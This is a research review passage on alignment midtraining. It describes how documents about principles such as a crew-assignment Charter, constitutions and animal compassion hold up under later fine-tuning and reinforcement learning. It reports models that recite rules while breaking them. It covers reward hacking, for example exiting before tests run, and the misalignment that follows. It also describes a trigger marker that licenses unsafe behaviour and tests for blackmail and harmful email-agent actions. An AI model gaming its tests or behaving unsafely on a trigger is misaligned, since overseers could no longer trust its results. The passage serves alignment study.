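Developers can't demonstrate every situation, so they want documents to cover the rest. Seven of the Charter's rules can decide which crew gets a voyage. Baines and colleagues described all seven in the documents but fine-tuned the models on examples that depended on only five. These examples clearly favoured the Charter. The models learned the five demonstrated rules with or without the Charter documents.

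On the two undemonstrated rules, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly in 53% of cases with Charter documents and 19% without them. For Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 37% and 26%. The documents helped both models, but even GLM-4.5-Air still broke these rules almost half the time. The documents also included worked examples of the two rules, and replacing those with general descriptions reduced the gain.

Worked examples strengthened the effect in the ambiguous setting too. Charter documents that included them raised Gemma 3 12B's rate of Charter choices from 22% to 65%, while documents with only descriptions raised it to 37%. Some of the apparent learning from explained principles may therefore come from demonstrations in the documents.

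Fine-tuning on part of a specification can weaken a model's adherence to the rest. In a second setting, the researchers invented a programming language called Python 4, described eight of its rules in documents, and demonstrated four of them in fine-tuning examples. After about 1,000 examples, GLM-4.5-Air's use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76% to 91%, while its use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%. The model often avoided those four by solving the problem another way.

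### Why the results differ

The three studies differ in their documents, the training that followed and the tests.

| | *Model Spec Midtraining* | *Teaching Claude Why* | *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | reasons for accepting replacement and oversight | discussions of a constitution, and stories | an exact procedure for assigning crews |
| Later training | demonstrations that agree with the documents | general chat, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | examples that are ambiguous, conflict with the documents or omit some rules |
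| Main test | harmful actions by an email agent | blackmail and other honeypots | choices between crews |

Differences in later training explain much of the disagreement. In all three studies, documents helped when later training was consistent with them or didn't settle the question. Tice and colleagues' results also fit this pattern, since their alignment documents kept much of their effect through post-training that contained little about deception or power-seeking by an AI. Training examples that conflicted with the documents weakened the effect for both the Charter and the email agent, though by different amounts.

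The type of document may explain why the amounts differ. A constitution that condemns blackmail relies on concepts of honesty and harm that occur throughout the pretraining corpus. A rule that gives priority to the crew with the most deferrals this quarter doesn't rest on such widespread concepts, so a model must recall it exactly to follow it. A model could fail the Charter test by forgetting a threshold, but it hardly needs to remember a particular sentence of the constitution to recognise blackmail as wrong.

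The tests also differ in their demonstrations. In the clerk test, price is a simple alternative explanation that fits every ambiguous example, and many fine-tuned models already leaned towards it. In the email test, the demonstrations all showed aligned behaviour, and the pressure to misbehave came only from the situation. To find out which difference matters most, researchers could train a model on constitution documents and then fine-tune it on demonstrations in which a small, known share violates the constitution in realistic ways.

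### Stating a principle without following it

The two Charter-trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air chose the Charter crew 90% and 13% of the time, but a developer who tested them only by asking questions would have missed the difference. They did about equally well on a quiz about the Charter and listed similar criteria when asked how they would choose a crew. They also gave similar answers to general questions about rules and profit, such as whether to give an order to the supplier owed it under a fairness policy or to a cheaper one.

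The model that chose profit therefore still had the concept, since it could explain the Charter's distinctions, but it no longer held the value, even though it still endorsed the Charter. After ambiguous training, the Charter-trained model chose the Charter crew about equally often however much more that crew cost, but after the 164 conflicting examples, it chose that crew less often as the price rose.

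Reinforcement learning produced a similar separation without any conflicting examples. Baines and colleagues added the weight changes from Charter training to a finished Gemma 4 model and rewarded it for correct answers to ambiguous cases. When the model answered without written reasoning, the documents gave it only an 8-point advantage over a control. When it wrote out its reasoning, it often considered the Charter's criteria, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, but then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

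Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a comparable gap with reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. Learning to reward hack can cause emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting, which uses a prompt during training that describes the hacking as acceptable, can prevent this misalignment. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether training on documents beforehand could also prevent it.

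Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, and judged its own hacks more favourably. But when it learned to hack through reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the other models. An inoculation prompt did work on the original model.

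Other documents linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine whether an act is right. The original model had no strong association between the two. After training on these documents and then learning to hack, it gave consequentialist reasons more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model, and their document set was tiny compared with its pretraining corpus, so a larger set might work better.

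Adding a new association isn't always reliable either. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a marker and wrote documents saying that AIs may behave unsafely only where it appears. They then fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on harmful advice with the marker present. Without the marker, the model misbehaved in 17% of broad tests, compared with 41% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but no documents. The benefit did not reliably extend to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts resembling those from training could still trigger the unsafe behaviour.

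If a model can state a principle without following it, the principle's wording may poorly predict the effects of training on it. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested this with 66 values from Claude's constitution. They trained a separate model on each of 49 of these values, measured how training changed that model's adherence to the others, and tried to predict these changes from how similar the values were.

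Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted the changes, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between a model's activations when it applied the values predicted them better, with a correlation of up to 0.45. The highest correlation such a measure could reach was about 0.89, so much of the variation between values remains unexplained. Even so, a developer who wants to know which other values will shift would learn more from a model's activations when it applies a value than from the text of its constitution.

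### Compassion for animals

Standard safety training includes little about animal welfare, so the topic is a useful test of whether documents can instil a value that later training neither supports nor opposes. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, generated about 2,500 documents linking compassion for animals to helpful, harmless and honest AI. The documents present attention to welfare as a practice of competent institutions that leads to better results. They rely more on association than on moral argument, and don't tell the model to care about animals.

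The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on these documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They tested both models with 26 questions, using a language model to judge each answer on criteria such as whether it considered the animals' interests and suggested less harmful alternatives. They then fine-tuned both models on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals and repeated the test.

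| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' initial advantage is hard to attribute to their format, because they supplied 5.12 million tokens about compassion while the answers supplied only 0.19 million. Most of the advantage disappeared after further training on 2,500 unrelated examples, and nearly all of it after 5,000, so a value can fade even when nothing in later training contradicts it.

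Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that Tice and colleagues' documents had a more lasting effect, and suggest that the order of training may explain this. Tice and colleagues trained base models on their documents, whereas this model had already gone through instruction training. The test may also partly measure how well a model answers questions in general. Ordinary fine-tuning raised an untreated base model's score from 10.2% to 17–20%, and both compassion-trained models scored higher after 5,000 unrelated examples than after 2,500.

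The effect on compassion for people lasted longer. Even after further fine-tuning, models trained on the animal documents showed more compassion for people than models trained on documents about urban density, although the animal documents never mentioned people. The test had only 15 questions, and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Still, the result suggests that the documents strengthened a broader concept of compassion as well as specific associations with animals.
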